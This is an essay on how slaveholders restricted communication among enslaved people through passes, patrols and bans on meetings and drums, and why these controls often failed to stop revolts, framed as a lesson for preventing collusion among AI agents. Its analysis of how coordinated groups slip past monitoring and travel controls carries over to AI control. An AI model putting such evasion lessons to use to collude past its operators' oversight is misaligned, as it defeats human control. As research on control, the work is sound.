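# Controls on communication among enslaved people, what they prevented, and what they imply for preventing collusion among AI agents

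## Slave revolts and what counts as preventing one

From about 1660 to 1865, slaveholders in the British, French and Portuguese colonies of the Americas, and in the countries that succeeded them, kept millions of people in hereditary bondage and feared that those people would rise together. To prevent this, slaveholders and their governments restricted where enslaved people could go, whom they could meet and what they could read. They also put people who spoke different languages to work side by side and paid for information about plots. How far these controls prevented revolts, and how far armed force did, is a historical question that now bears on the control of AI agents, which are AI models that work toward a goal by taking actions with software tools. Companies run many agents at once and want to stop them from colluding, which means cooperating in ways their operator has not allowed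 and would not want. Enslaved people had every reason to resist, and saying that a control "worked" means only that it gave slaveholders what they wanted.

### Why slaveholders feared contact between plantations

Each English colony wrote its own slave code, though the colonies borrowed from one another. Barbados enacted the first comprehensive code in 1661, Jamaica adapted it in 1664, and South Carolina copied a revised Jamaican version in 1691. Louis XIV issued a single Code Noir for the French colonies in 1685. The colonies' populations differed more than their laws did. According to *Rebellions and Conspiracies*, a history page by the Slavery and Remembrance project, 90 percent of the more than 11 million Africans whom traders forced across the Atlantic lived in the Caribbean islands and Brazil, and major revolts often broke out there.

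People on one estate could seldom hold out alone against a militia, least of all on the North American mainland. The historian Eugene Genovese, in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), puts the average slaveholding at one hundred to two hundred people in the sugar colonies and about twenty in the Old South. A sizable revolt therefore required people from several estates to meet, and legislators knew on what occasions they did. In June 1680 Virginia's assembly passed *An act for preventing Negroes Insurrections*. Its preamble, in Encyclopedia Virginia's text, calls large meetings of enslaved people "under pretence of feasts and burialls" a matter "of dangerous consequence."

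A *revolt* here means a collective, violent or openly defiant attempt by enslaved people to end or escape their enslavement. A *conspiracy* is a plan for revolt, real or alleged, that somebody exposed before the revolt began. Virginia's legislators also distinguished the two in the title of their 1723 statute, *An Act directing the trial of Slaves, committing capital crimes*, which goes on to mention "conspiracies and insurrections." *Prevention* means keeping a revolt from beginning when it otherwise would have, and *suppression* means defeating one that has begun.

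Genovese ranks four revolts as the most important in English-speaking North America: New York City in 1712, Stono in South Carolina in 1739, southern Louisiana in 1811, and Nat Turner's revolt in Southampton County, Virginia, in 1831. He adds three conspiracies: Pointe Coupée, Louisiana, in 1795, Gabriel's in Richmond in 1800, and Denmark Vesey's in Charleston in 1822. He considers the alleged New York conspiracy of 1741 largely a figment of white hysteria, and historians dispute whether some other conspiracies were real.

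### What a revolt needs

To organize a revolt, someone has to contact and recruit people outside their own household or estate, risking betrayal with every approach. The recruits need an agreed time or signal, because a group that rises early warns the militia. Each recruit also needs some confidence that the others will turn out. Genovese compares revolt leaders with the leaders of maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and often fought on from forests or mountains. With a little luck, a maroon leader could break off a fight, survive a defeat and learn from it, while a revolt leader usually had to risk everything on a single attempt with people who had never tried one before.

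Enslaved people seem to have especially lacked confidence in one another. Thomas Wentworth Higginson, a white abolitionist who commanded a regiment of formerly enslaved men in the American Civil War, wondered why people so brave had not kept the South in constant insurrection. His own explanation, in *Army Life in a Black Regiment* (1869), relies on racial temperament and religious faith. "The shrewder men" in the regiment gave him more practical answers. They said that they had had no money, no arms, no drill, no organization and, "above all, no mutual confidence," and that it was a tradition among them that somebody always betrayed an insurrection.

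Social scientists call this difficulty a *collective action problem*. Everyone would gain if all acted, but each person is safer leaving the risk to others. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* (Marcum and Skarbek, 2014) applies the idea to slave ships, where crews tortured and killed conspirators.

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001), a book about how groups coordinate, distinguishes two problems that can keep people from acting together and that call for different remedies. In a free-rider problem, nobody wants to take part, whatever the others do, so people need some further motive, such as a penalty for staying out. In a coordination problem, each person wants to take part if enough others will, but is unsure whether they will. Chwe treats rebellion against a regime as a coordination problem. If he is right, a regime that restricts communication targets what rebels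 need most. If free riding was the main obstacle, people would have held back even if they could talk freely, and the restrictions deserve less credit for preventing revolts.

As Genovese reconstructs the plan, Vesey quoted Jesus, "He that is not with me is against me," and meant to make neutrality as dangerous as joining, which would counter free riding. He also meant to take Charleston with a small force, expecting thousands to follow once they saw the city fall. Some three hundred rebels with a similar expectation came close to seizing Bahia, in Brazil, in 1835.

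People who will each act only if the others do face a coordination problem. To solve it, they need *common knowledge* of the plan, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Suppose two people on neighboring estates each hear that a rising will begin on Saturday, and each will go only if the other goes. If neither knows that the other has heard, both stay home. If the first learns that the second has heard, but the second doesn't know this, the second still has no reason to expect company and stays home. The first can work that out and stays home too. They can get common knowledge by hearing the news together, face to face. One speech at a funeral can create it among a whole crowd, which a hundred separate whispers may never do. In Chwe's account, this is why censors go after mass meetings, flags and even graffiti.

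Chwe does not suppose that people reason through an endless chain of "she knows that I know." People recognize from experience the situations that produce common knowledge, such as eye contact, and a weaker condition (I think it very likely that you think it very likely) may be enough. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, also find the strict requirement too restrictive for studying revolt on a network and propose a looser one called factional belief.

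Who knows whom matters as much as how many people know each other. Chwe imagines four people, each willing to act only if at least three of the four do, and each able to tell the people they are linked to that they are willing. If the links form a square, each person knows of three willing people, counting themselves. But nobody acts, because nobody can tell what a neighbor has heard from the person at the opposite corner. If the same number of links instead forms a triangle with the fourth person linked to one corner, the three people in the triangle act, because each knows the others are willing and knows that they all know this.

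Families and workmates on a plantation probably resembled the triangle. Closing the roads would have left such groups intact but small. In the simulations in Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999), close-knit ties favored revolt when people needed only a few companions, and scattered ties to distant acquaintances favored it when they needed many. People facing an armed white majority needed many companions, so the simulations give some theoretical support to the slaveholders' worry about contact between estates.

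### Thresholds and the missing link

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how individual decisions of this sort add up. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, as the person sees them.

Granovetter imagines a hundred people in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting. He then replaces the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2, which raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so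 the riot ends with one person.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at the first r for which F(r) = r. In the altered crowd only one person in a hundred has a threshold of 1 percent or lower, so F(1%) = 1% and everything halts there. The jump is not peculiar to an evenly spread crowd. With thresholds in a bell curve around an average of 25, Granovetter found that about six people at most end up acting so long as the standard deviation stays below roughly 12.2. Just above that figure, nearly all hundred do.

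On this account, people in a quiet district may be as ready to rise as people in a district that revolts. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." The example also suggests that a regime that cannot make anyone want freedom less might still stop a revolt with little effort, by removing the right person or intercepting the right message.

That suggestion assumes that everyone can see everyone else, which fits a crowd in a square better than a conspiracy. Granovetter knew that real riots are more scattered, and when he let people give their friends' behavior more weight than that of strangers, the cascade through the original hundred usually collapsed, most often to a single rioter. Chance has a similar effect. If crowds of a hundred are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, at most one person acts in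 about half of them. Separating people into small groups should therefore make each group more likely to stall, but it also gives them more separate chances to start. If each gathering has a one in ten chance of turning into a large riot, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten gatherings does.

People in the square also act openly, one after another, without talking first, whereas conspirators talk before they act. If the two people with threshold 2 in the altered crowd can speak to each other beforehand, the riot still grows to a hundred. Once the instigator moves, each needs one more companion, and each can be that companion for the other, so they join together. That makes three rioters, the person with threshold 3 follows, and the rest join in turn. Chwe found in 1999 that, in general, the extreme sensitivity to a few early people depends heavily on assuming that communication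 never runs both ways.

A further assumption is that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) drops this assumption and lets people sometimes join too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3 percent. In crowds of a hundred, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody when people followed their thresholds exactly. With the errors, the cascades reached everybody within about 25 rounds of decisions. In crowds of a thousand, they took about ten rounds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

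So a gap in the chain protects a regime less than Granovetter's example implies, at least where the groups are large and people have time to decide. Enslaved rebels rarely had that time. Someone who rose alone on a Georgia plantation could not wait through 25 rounds for the neighbors to join. Judging by these models, cutting a single link seems to protect fairly well against a spontaneous outbreak but poorly against people who can still talk in pairs.

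### Four effects a control can have

A control on communication can prevent a revolt in three ways. It can keep people on different estates from meeting. It can keep a plan from spreading among people who do meet, by making them afraid to raise it with a stranger or put it in writing. It can also expose a plan that has already spread. A control that only helps to defeat people who have already risen, for example by getting word to the militia sooner, counts as suppression.

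The patrol alone could do all of this. It was a group of white residents, often drawn from the militia, who checked passes and broke up gatherings. Its members might turn back a traveler one night, catch a messenger the next, and ride against rebels once a revolt had begun. Praise or blame for patrols as a whole is therefore weak evidence about how well the control of communication worked.

Exposure counts as prevention only if the conspiracy was real and would have gone ahead. Suppression is hard to classify because a regime that crushes every revolt also discourages the next one. Genovese writes that after the failures of Gabriel, Vesey and Turner, Black preachers increasingly understood that revolt would be suicidal and, with a few important exceptions, counseled survival. When no revolt begins for this reason, armed force has prevented it, rather than controls on communication. In Granovetter's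 terms, force raises people's thresholds, meaning how many others must join before they will. A ban on meetings may leave thresholds unchanged but keep people from learning one another's.

### When a control deserves the credit

A control counts as preventing a revolt only if there is reason to think the revolt would have begun without it. The fact that quiet years followed a strict law is not such a reason.

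The laws often came after the revolts. South Carolina passed its code in 1740, right after Stono, and Slavery and Remembrance describes a flurry of new restrictions following revolts across the Americas. But in those same months the authorities were also executing people and calling out troops, and any of these measures could account for the calm that followed. The mainland was usually calm anyway. By Genovese's ranking, English-speaking North America had no revolt on the scale of Stono for the next 72 years, and Virginia, which had its own older code, had none on that scale until 1831. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the quiet after 1740 about what the new South Carolina law added.

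Enforcement was also uneven throughout the period, according to Slavery and Remembrance, which notes that after a revolt, frightened whites pressed their leaders to apply repressive laws already on the books. The date of a statute is therefore a poor guide to the controls enslaved people faced when they travelled.

Force, numbers and terrain differed from place to place, as the laws did. Higginson's soldiers explained the absence of revolt by a lack of organization, mutual confidence, arms, and mountain passes like those the maroons of Jamaica defended. Controls on communication might have caused the first two but could not have caused the others. Genovese thinks the odds were decisive in the Old South, because a people that finds defeat virtually certain over a long period will choose not to try. He points to enslaved people on ships in the domestic slave trade who rebelled and steered for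 Haiti or for British protection. They had come from the same plantations, under the same laws, so the will to revolt had evidently survived both. Their revolts don't show whether poor odds or controls on communication had held them back on the plantations, because the ship both improved their odds and put them all in one place.

Cases where fewer things change at once give better evidence. Jamaica and South Carolina had closely related codes from 1691, yet Genovese counts Jamaica, with its huge Black majority, among the places where revolts were most frequent and intense. The wording of the code doesn't explain that difference. Comparing similar places with different laws is more useful still, as is studying a single place where patrols lapsed while the garrison stayed. If conspiracies there reached further or turned more often into revolts after the lapse, the patrols had been limiting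 them.

Evidence from inside a plan can show whether a control worked, even without any comparison. If a patrol stopped a messenger, or a group stayed home because it never learned the date, that shows a control affecting a particular revolt. Such evidence can also show that a control failed. If conspirators recruited across many estates while a ban on meeting was in full force, the ban failed to stop contact, even if an informer later ruined the plan.

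Records of this sort tend to make informers look more effective than passes, because a plot exposed by an informer led to arrests and a trial, while a conversation prevented by travel restrictions left no trace. Officials could also imagine plots, as they largely did in New York in 1741. Genovese allows that they may have hidden some real revolts, though hardly any large ones.

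## Passes and patrols

To keep people on different estates from meeting, legislators forbade enslaved people to leave the slaveholder's land without a *pass*, or *ticket*, a written permission stating place and time. Virginia's 1680 act, in Encyclopedia Virginia's text, required a certificate from "his master, mistris or overseer," who could grant one only "upon perticuler and necessary occasions." Anyone caught without a certificate went to the nearest constable, who had to give twenty lashes and send the person home. County courts and parish churches had to publish the law every six months, but nobody had the job of looking for travelers, so enforcement depended largely on chance encounters for almost half a century. Virginia's assembly did not order the militia to form patrols until 1727, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Slave Patrols Didn’t Just Oppress Enslaved People* (2026).

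South Carolina acted sooner, ordering its militia in 1704 to punish any Black person found away from home without a pass, according to Salemson's *Slave Patrols* (2006). After the Stono revolt, legislators put the wording of the pass into the code of 1740. In the University of New Brunswick's transcript, it begins "PERMIT this slave to be absent from" and has blanks for the plantation, the parish, the number of days or hours, and the date. An addressed letter or the company of a white person could replace the pass. Someone with none of these faced up to twenty lashes. Any white person could stop and examine a traveler, chase and "moderately correct" one who refused, and lawfully kill one who struck back.

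Georgia copied its neighbor's patrols in 1757. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Slave Patrols* describes groups of up to seven, each patrolling a district twelve miles square. They rode the roads at night and made every enslaved person they met show a pass, which named the owner and stated where the bearer could go, when, and for how long.

### One ticket, from signature to inspection

Suppose a South Carolina planter in the 1740s sends an enslaved carpenter to work on another estate for two days. The planter fills in the blanks on a ticket and signs it. The prescribed wording has no space for the carpenter's name, destination or errand. Unless the planter adds them, another man from the same plantation could carry the ticket, or the carpenter could spend his evening somewhere else.

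The signature was not much of a safeguard either. The act accepted a signature from the owner, anyone else in charge of the bearer, or a third person acting on their orders, and a stranger on the road had little to compare it with. The act set a £20 forfeit for writing a ticket for someone else's slave without the owner's consent, but none of the ticket clauses penalized owners who signed too freely.

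The control also depended on the carpenter meeting somebody who would ask to see a pass. In South Carolina before the Civil War, most patrol beats covered ten to fifteen miles, and a patrol was typically a handful of men on horseback, according to South Carolina Public Radio (2018). Patrols also had to search people's quarters and break up gatherings, which took them off the road. A Georgia district of twelve miles by twelve covers 144 square miles, so if one full patrol of seven was out at night, each man had about twenty square miles to watch.

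Enslaved travelers learned how the patrols moved. The fullest account is Sally Hadden's 2001 book on patrols in Virginia and the Carolinas, which Johnson reviewed in *Slaveholders on Guard* (2002). Mounted men had trouble crossing creeks, rivers and swamps, so these often marked the edge of a patrol's beat. People who wanted to travel unseen waited in the woods or swamps beside the road until the patrollers, many of whom drank on duty, went home in the early hours. If a patrol found them, some ran for the county line. Others ran for home, expecting their owners to keep the patrol off the property. Owners won most disputes over whether patrollers could follow them there, although in Georgia patrols had the legal right to enter any plantation without a warrant, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia.

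Enslaved people could also avoid passes and patrols by traveling on water. South Carolina's 1740 act banned them from keeping boats, canoes or horses, partly because trading trips gave them a chance to "plot and confederate together." But they could still take boats that belonged to slaveholders. In 1800 four men left Sapelo Island, Georgia, in a cypress canoe more than twenty feet long. Savannah and Augusta organized river patrols, though mainly to stop theft from the docks.

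Lawful travel was the hardest gap to close, because slaveholders made money from it. In the 1740 act, legislators complained of owners who let enslaved people find work wherever they pleased in return for a fixed payment. The act required a further ticket for this, and fined owners £10 for letting people work elsewhere without one and anyone who employed them £5 a day. Enslaved people from the country could carry goods to sell in Charleston if they had a license listing the quantity and quality. A man could even carry a gun to hunt if he had a ticket renewed every month. Patrols had no reason to detain people traveling with any of these permissions.

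Anyone, including a patroller, who beat an enslaved person without good cause while that person was on an owner's lawful business forfeited forty shillings to the parish poor. If the injury kept the person from working, the attacker also owed the owner fifteen shillings for each lost day and the cost of treatment. The clause protected the owner's labor supply, and it gave a cautious patroller some reason to accept a doubtful ticket.

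### How regularly patrols rode

White residents often disliked patrol duty. In Georgia they could hire substitutes or pay a fine for staying away, and much of the work fell to men who owned no slaves and sometimes resented protecting planters. The grand jury of Chatham County, which includes Savannah, complained in the mid-1790s of trouble enforcing patrol service, and another in Greene County, in the heart of the plantation belt, complained that the patrols were lax. By 1819 Savannah was paying its watchmen a dollar a night.

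Hadden's findings suggest that patrolling was not only poor men's work. In Norfolk County, Virginia, as many as two-thirds of the early eighteenth-century patrollers she traced owned slaves, and in Amelia County as many as half did. All the captains were slaveholders. *Investigating Patrollers*, the historian Mark Smith's review of her book in Commonplace, says she compares patrol service to modern jury duty because people found it onerous and tried to avoid it but thought it important.

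Patrolling rose and fell with fear. Hadden traces surges during revolt scares, the American Revolution and the Civil War, when lawmakers added patrols and widened their powers. But armies needed the same men, and Smith notes that war sometimes made patrols less effective. Hadden argues that in quieter times, having patrols made slaveholders complacent. Johnson finds this argument peculiar because he sees a standing paramilitary campaign as a sign of the opposite.

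Enslaved people went out at night even where patrols rode. The historian Stephanie Camp's work, which *Fugitivism* (2016) summarizes, describes enslaved women who seldom fled far, largely because of their families, but who slipped away from their cabins to meet others deep in the woods, where they worshipped or danced.

Smith thinks Hadden's book suggests why the Old South had so few large revolts. It is hard to test whether patrols were the reason, because they were most active when troops were also ready. The Georgia complaints are weak evidence against it, since grand juries there thought the patrols were failing, yet none of the major revolts on Genovese's list took place in Georgia. But the juries may have had high standards, and even a lax patrol might have frightened people.

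### Forged passes and flight

Many slaveholders suspected that people who escaped from them carried forged passes. Wallace (2017), in *Fugitive Slave Advertisements and the Rebelliousness of Enslaved People*, assembled data on 1,832 fugitives whose owners advertised for them in Georgia and Maryland newspapers between 1790 and 1810. The owners described 45 of them, about 2.5 percent, as literate.

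That is a poor guide to how many forged passes were in use. Owners had reasons to play down what fugitives could do, and History Today's *Runaway Reading* treats phrases such as "acquired a pass" as deliberately vague. One person who could write could also forge passes for others who could not. Billey Waugh left a plantation in Buckingham County, Virginia, in May 1799 with his wife, Judah, and a man named Billy Pitcher, and their owner expected Waugh to have written passes for all three. But an owner who wrote that somebody had "probably" forged a pass was usually guessing.

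Individual advertisements show how a forgery could work. James Smith of Dumfries, Virginia, suspected that Isaac Osborn, who left in 1798, would use a paper signed with the name of a previous owner. A blacksmith named Jack, who left Screven County, Georgia, had forged a pass before, according to his owner, and was probably heading for his wife in Savannah. Frank, a carpenter from a plantation near Dorchester, South Carolina, may not have needed to forge anything, because the 1740 act accepted an addressed letter in place of a ticket. After his capture in 1794, he persuaded his captor to let him travel home alone with a newspaper and some letters for his owner, and he disappeared again.

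South Carolina's 1740 code banned teaching enslaved people to write but did not ban teaching them to read. Monaghan (2000), in *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free*, attributes the difference to slaveholders' fear of forged passes.

Despite forgeries and evasions, few people who fled stayed free. *Fugitives from Injustice* (Bolton, 2006) cites an estimate by the historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger that by 1860 about 50,000 people a year were leaving their owners for some length of time. Most returned or were caught before an advertisement appeared. The 1860 census counted only 803 who were still at large after a year. Bolton also gives other estimates of lasting escapes, as high as 3,000 a year, but even that would be only about 6% of departures.

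Passes and patrols partly explain this. A fugitive had to get past one white person after another, any of whom could demand papers and might be paid for a capture. South Carolina's 1740 act offered twenty shillings for each captured fugitive and fifteen pence for every mile of the journey back. Distance, hunger, dogs and jails also brought people back, and many had never meant to leave for good, so the share of returns due to passes is unknown. But the 50,000 departures a year also show that passes did not stop people from leaving the plantation for days or weeks at a time, and people planning a revolt could do a good deal in less time than that.

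### Barbados, 1661 to 1816

The longest test of pass rules comes from Barbados, which had them from 1661. The island was small, flat and crowded. Over the next century and a half, it had two widespread conspiracies, a long quiet period, and then a single revolt. The main account used here is *The Slave-Drivers' War* by the historian Hilary Beckles (1985).

The conspiracies that spread across estates came early, in 1675 and 1692. Both came to light because someone within the enslaved community betrayed them. If pass rules had been preventing contact between estates, neither plan should have spread so far.

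After a small aborted attempt in Bridgetown in 1701, Barbados had no known attempt at revolt for 115 years. The pass rules are a doubtful explanation, since planters boasted that they barely enforced such laws. Most enslaved people could travel the island widely to trade and see friends, and planters cited this as proof of their mildness. The speaker of the island's assembly called the slave laws a "disgrace" but said that they had largely become "dead letters." He was defending the planters, so he had a motive to exaggerate how little the laws were enforced. Still, the assembly had been discussing the "relaxed state of the police" before the 1816 revolt. The seventeenth-century code remained in force on paper, according to the African Institute, an abolitionist body in London.

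So for at least part of the quiet period, enslaved people moved about freely and did not revolt. Something other than travel restrictions must have prevented revolts in those years. Planters said they had been easing conditions since about 1750, so stricter enforcement may have helped prevent revolts in the decades before.

The plan for 1816 began to take shape after November 1815, when the assembly rejected a bill from London for registering enslaved people. Many enslaved people had heard that the bill would free them and that the planters were blocking it. Jackey, the head *driver* at Simmons plantation in the parish of St. Philip, coordinated the preparations. A driver was an enslaved person whom the slaveholder put in charge of others. Jackey called leaders from nearby plantations to meetings at his home. John, also at Simmons, carried messages across the southern and central parishes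 and kept Bussa, the chief driver at Bayleys plantation, informed. Three free men of color helped to recruit, and one of them, Cain Davis, held meetings on plantations in two parishes. On Good Friday, April 12, the organizers settled the final details at River plantation under cover of a dance.

The revolt is named after Bussa, and island tradition holds that he was its chief leader, but Beckles found no specific evidence that he was. Confessions from the trials suggest a looser arrangement, in which each plantation had its own group and leader, and the leaders met. Beckles lists 22 principal organizers from 15 plantations. Fourteen were drivers, four were craftsmen or had another named post, one was a domestic servant named Nanny Grigg, and three have no recorded occupation.

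<br>

Drivers were well placed to organize. Their work gave them authority over others and a reason to be trusted away from home, so a patrol that met one on the road would have had little cause for alarm. Their authority may have mattered as much as their freedom to travel, especially since planters said that most people could travel anyway. Nothing in Beckles's account suggests that a pass check delayed the messengers between the first meetings and the last.

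The revolt began on the evening of Easter Sunday, April 14, three days early, which the governor blamed on a drunk rebel. The rebels burned cane fields to signal to groups in other parishes that it had started. It spread over more than half the island, and Beckles tentatively estimates that about 3,900 enslaved men fought a roughly equal number of militiamen and soldiers. The rebels had few guns. News took about five hours to reach the garrison fifteen miles away, and the regular troops did not march until ten the next morning, but they and the militia crushed the revolt within three days. By September the authorities had executed 144 people under martial law. An anonymous writer put the total killed in battle and by execution at a little under a thousand.

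Officials on the island were catching individual runaways in those same years. Between 1811 and 1816 the *Barbados Mercury* listed more than 200 captured runaways, many of them skilled workers. In May 1811, the public lockup in Bridgetown held 28 people for running away. Officials could therefore catch many people who left and still miss a plan that passed from parish to parish for months.

### Why planning was harder to stop than flight

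A fugitive has to avoid capture for days or weeks, while a messenger may have to avoid it for only an evening. Suppose each night on the road carries a one in ten chance of meeting a patrol. A fugitive who must travel for fourteen nights would avoid the patrols about 23 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a messenger who visits the next estate and returns before morning.

A conspiracy takes many such trips, and over twenty of them a patrol would probably stop somebody. Capture ended a fugitive's escape, but a messenger caught without a pass could expect a whipping for being absent, and the plan survived unless he talked or was carrying something in writing. Patrollers met plenty of people who were out visiting a spouse or going to a dance, and a messenger's absence looked no different. Henry Bibb, who was enslaved in Kentucky, wanted to learn to write passes partly so that he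 could visit people on neighboring estates more often than the occasional Sunday his owner allowed. Newspaper advertisements for runaways would not have recorded such visits.

The arrangement in Barbados also needed few travelers. If each plantation has its own group, one member of each can carry the plan between plantations while the rest stay home. Fifteen plantations would need about fifteen people with a good excuse to be out. The slaveholding economy relied on errands, markets and hired labor, so enslaved people had such excuses every week. Gabriel's recruiters likewise worked across plantation boundaries around Richmond in 1800, while Virginia's pass laws were in force.

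Passes may still have made planning slower and riskier, particularly for field workers with no errands to run. Plots would then have depended on a few drivers, craftsmen and free people, any of whom could be caught or turn informer. Passes may also have kept some plans from spreading beyond a single estate. The evidence from Barbados suggests that passes did not stop determined organizers, but it cannot rule out these weaker effects.

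When white officials were most afraid, they stopped relying on passes. During the Civil War, patrols in Atlanta began arresting any Black person they found on the streets after nine at night, with or without a pass.

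## Bans on gatherings, drums and horns

Passes controlled individual travelers. Legislators also tried to control what people did together by restricting who could meet, how many could walk in a group and what sounds they could make.

### What the laws banned

In Virginia, fear of meetings led legislators to require a pass, or certificate, for travel. The 1680 act opens with a complaint about feasts and burials, but no clause in Encyclopedia Virginia's text bans either. The act's other main precaution was a ban on carrying weapons. Legislators apparently assumed that people who could not travel could not gather in large numbers. Enslaved people on the same plantation could still bury their dead together, and a slaveholder who considered a funeral elsewhere a necessary occasion could write certificates for the mourners.

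Other legislators banned meetings directly. New York's first slave code, in 1702, forbade enslaved people to meet in groups of three or more away from their owners' property without permission. The penalty was up to forty lashes. Such a limit works only if somebody sees the group. One night in April 1712, about 25 people (some accounts say 50 or more) gathered at midnight in New York City with guns, clubs, knives and hatchets. They set fire to an outhouse and attacked the residents who came to look, killing nine. The assembly passed a harsher code that December.

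The French rule depended on ownership instead of numbers. Article XVI of the Code Noir of 1685, in the National Park Service's transcription, forbade people "who belong to different masters" to gather by day or night, "under the pretext of a wedding or other excuse." The ban applied everywhere, including on an owner's property, and especially on major roads and in isolated places. The minimum punishment was whipping and branding with a fleur-de-lis, and a judge could sentence repeat offenders to death. Slaveholders who allowed such meetings had to pay a fine and compensate their neighbors for any damage. The article did not restrict meetings among people with the same owner. In terms of Chwe's diagrams, the rule was meant to cut the ties between close-knit groups but not those within them.

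South Carolina's assembly combined several of these ideas in an act of May 1740, eight months after the Stono revolt. The assembly called restraints on meetings "absolutely necessary to the safety of this Province," above all on Saturday nights, Sundays and holidays. No more than seven enslaved men could travel together on a high road without a white person, and anyone who saw a larger group could seize the men and give them up to twenty lashes. Magistrates could break up any meeting that might disturb the peace. A slaveholder who allowed people from other plantations to hold a public meeting or feast on his land forfeited £10. Half went to whoever sued him within a month, which gave neighbors a reason to report the gathering.

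### Drums and horns as signals

The same clause of the 1740 act covered drums, horns and "other loud instruments," because people could use them to "give sign or notice to one another." Slaveholders who permitted these instruments also forfeited £10. Another clause fined anyone who fired a gun at night without need. This removed another loud signal, although the legislators described the practice only as an "ill custom."

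A signal can replace the last and riskiest round of messages. Suppose people on ten plantations have agreed to revolt but have not chosen the night. If a messenger goes to each plantation and each messenger has a one in ten chance of meeting a patrol, all ten get through only about 35 percent of the time. If all ten groups can hear one drum, they get the news at the same time and nobody has to travel. The drum also makes the chosen night common knowledge among the groups, which separate messengers cannot easily do.

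But people could not use a drum to explain a plan. They had to agree beforehand what the sound would mean, either by meeting or by sending word. If people on the next plantation could hear a drum, so could their overseer, so it was of little use until the revolt began. Rebels also had other signals that no law could keep people from seeing. In Barbados in 1816, they burned cane fields. They needed no signal at all if they chose a date that everybody knew, such as a Sunday or the end of the Christmas holiday. A ban on drums could therefore make the start of a revolt less orderly, but it could hardly stop people from planning one.

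### Stono, 1739

On Sunday, September 9, 1739, about twenty enslaved people met near the Stono River, some twenty miles southwest of Charleston. Many probably came from the Kingdom of Kongo, in west-central Africa. They broke into a store, killed two storekeepers and took guns and ammunition. Then they marched toward Spanish Florida, beating drums and shouting "Liberty!" Governors there had promised freedom to fugitives from the British colonies. Some forty to sixty others joined them on the road, a few unwillingly. The rebels burned plantations and killed more than twenty white people before a mounted militia attacked them near the Edisto River. Some rebels escaped and fought again about a week later.

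Sunday was a day of rest, so nobody would have missed the rebels from the fields, and most slaveholders would have been in church. A law passed that August required white men to carry arms to church, but its penalties did not begin until September 29. Historians have suggested that the rebels chose a day when their opponents would be unarmed. Mark Smith has also proposed a religious reason, since many people from Kongo were Catholic and the feast of the Nativity of Mary fell the day before. Under either explanation, the calendar gave the rebels an occasion that lawmakers could not easily remove.

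Much less is known about how the twenty made their plan than about what they did on the road. Most of the surviving story comes from white officials' reports and family memory. In the 1930s George Cato told an interviewer what his family had passed down about the man who led the revolt. He said that more than a hundred people had been in line and that 44 stood their ground when the militia came. Neither source shows whether people on other plantations expected the march.

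A ban on large meetings would probably have made little difference to the planning, since twenty people could have agreed on a plan in a cabin or through a few conversations. The revolt grew afterward, much as Granovetter's crowd does, when people saw an armed group already in motion and needed no earlier meeting to know that others were acting. The drums probably helped by announcing the march to people who could not yet see it.

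The assembly seems to have written several clauses of the 1740 act in response to that march. It barred more than seven men from walking together on a high road, banned drums and singled out Sundays. William Bull, the lieutenant governor who signed the act, had come upon the rebels while riding with a few companions and escaped to raise the alarm. The limit on group size might have let someone stop the twenty men on their way to the store. Once they had guns, permission to whip them was of little use, and the militia had to stop them.

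### Saint-Domingue before 1791

The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, adopted the Code Noir in 1687. The code's ban on meetings between enslaved people from different plantations was more than a century old when the largest slave revolt in the Americas began there. According to *God knows what I do* (Eddins, 2022), planters had largely ignored night dances, burials and all-Black church services. The best-known gatherings were *calendas*, dances with drumming and often stick fighting, held especially around Catholic feast days.

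Officials did try to stop these gatherings. In January 1758 they burned François Mackandal, who had escaped from a northern plantation and whom they accused of running a network of poisoners. They had caught him at a calenda, so these gatherings could also help the authorities. In April the council at Cap Français, the colony's main northern town, set a fine of 300 livres for any planter who allowed drumming or night meetings. The authorities enforced it at least once, in August, against a plantation manager in Limonade who had allowed a calenda two weeks earlier.

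More rules followed, which suggests that people were not obeying the old ones. In 1765 officials created a special division of the rural police to eradicate calendas and escapes. In 1777 they forbade enslaved people to meet by day or night under the pretense of weddings or funerals, and again banned drumming and singing. Yet in 1785 the colony's Chamber of Agriculture complained that on holidays 2,000 people gathered in Cap Français with sticks, drank rum and danced while the police did nothing. The Chamber wanted a crackdown, so it may have inflated the figure, but its readers knew the public places it described.

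Eddins argues that these gatherings built solidarity between people of different African origins, trained men to fight and spread ideas of freedom. Her evidence is stronger on who attended than on what they said. Advertisements for runaways mention drummers, a coachman who attended every dance on certain plantations, and a man who went from estate to estate in 1766 on the pretext of a calenda. Eddins thinks he was probably speaking against slavery, but the advertisement does not record his conversations.

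In trial records from Marmelade, a district of new coffee plantations, witnesses in 1786 described secret meetings in banana groves that often drew as many as 200 people. They accused two of the organizers, Jérôme Pôteau and Télémaque, of preaching liberation and independence. Officials executed a third organizer, Jean Lodot, but never caught Pôteau or Télémaque. The meetings show that people could talk about freedom in large groups. They don't show that such talk led to the revolt that began five years later, since none of the three is known to have had a part in it.

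### The meetings of August 1791

The revolt began on the night of August 22. The historian Carolyn Fick, writing for the history site Island Luminous, describes a meeting on the night of August 14 near the Lenormand de Mézy sugar estate. About 200 people attended from plantations across the northern plain. They were coachmen, drivers, domestic servants and others whom planters trusted. They discussed the colony's politics, settled their plans and set a date. The Code Noir prohibited meetings like this one, which brought people with many different owners together on one estate at night.

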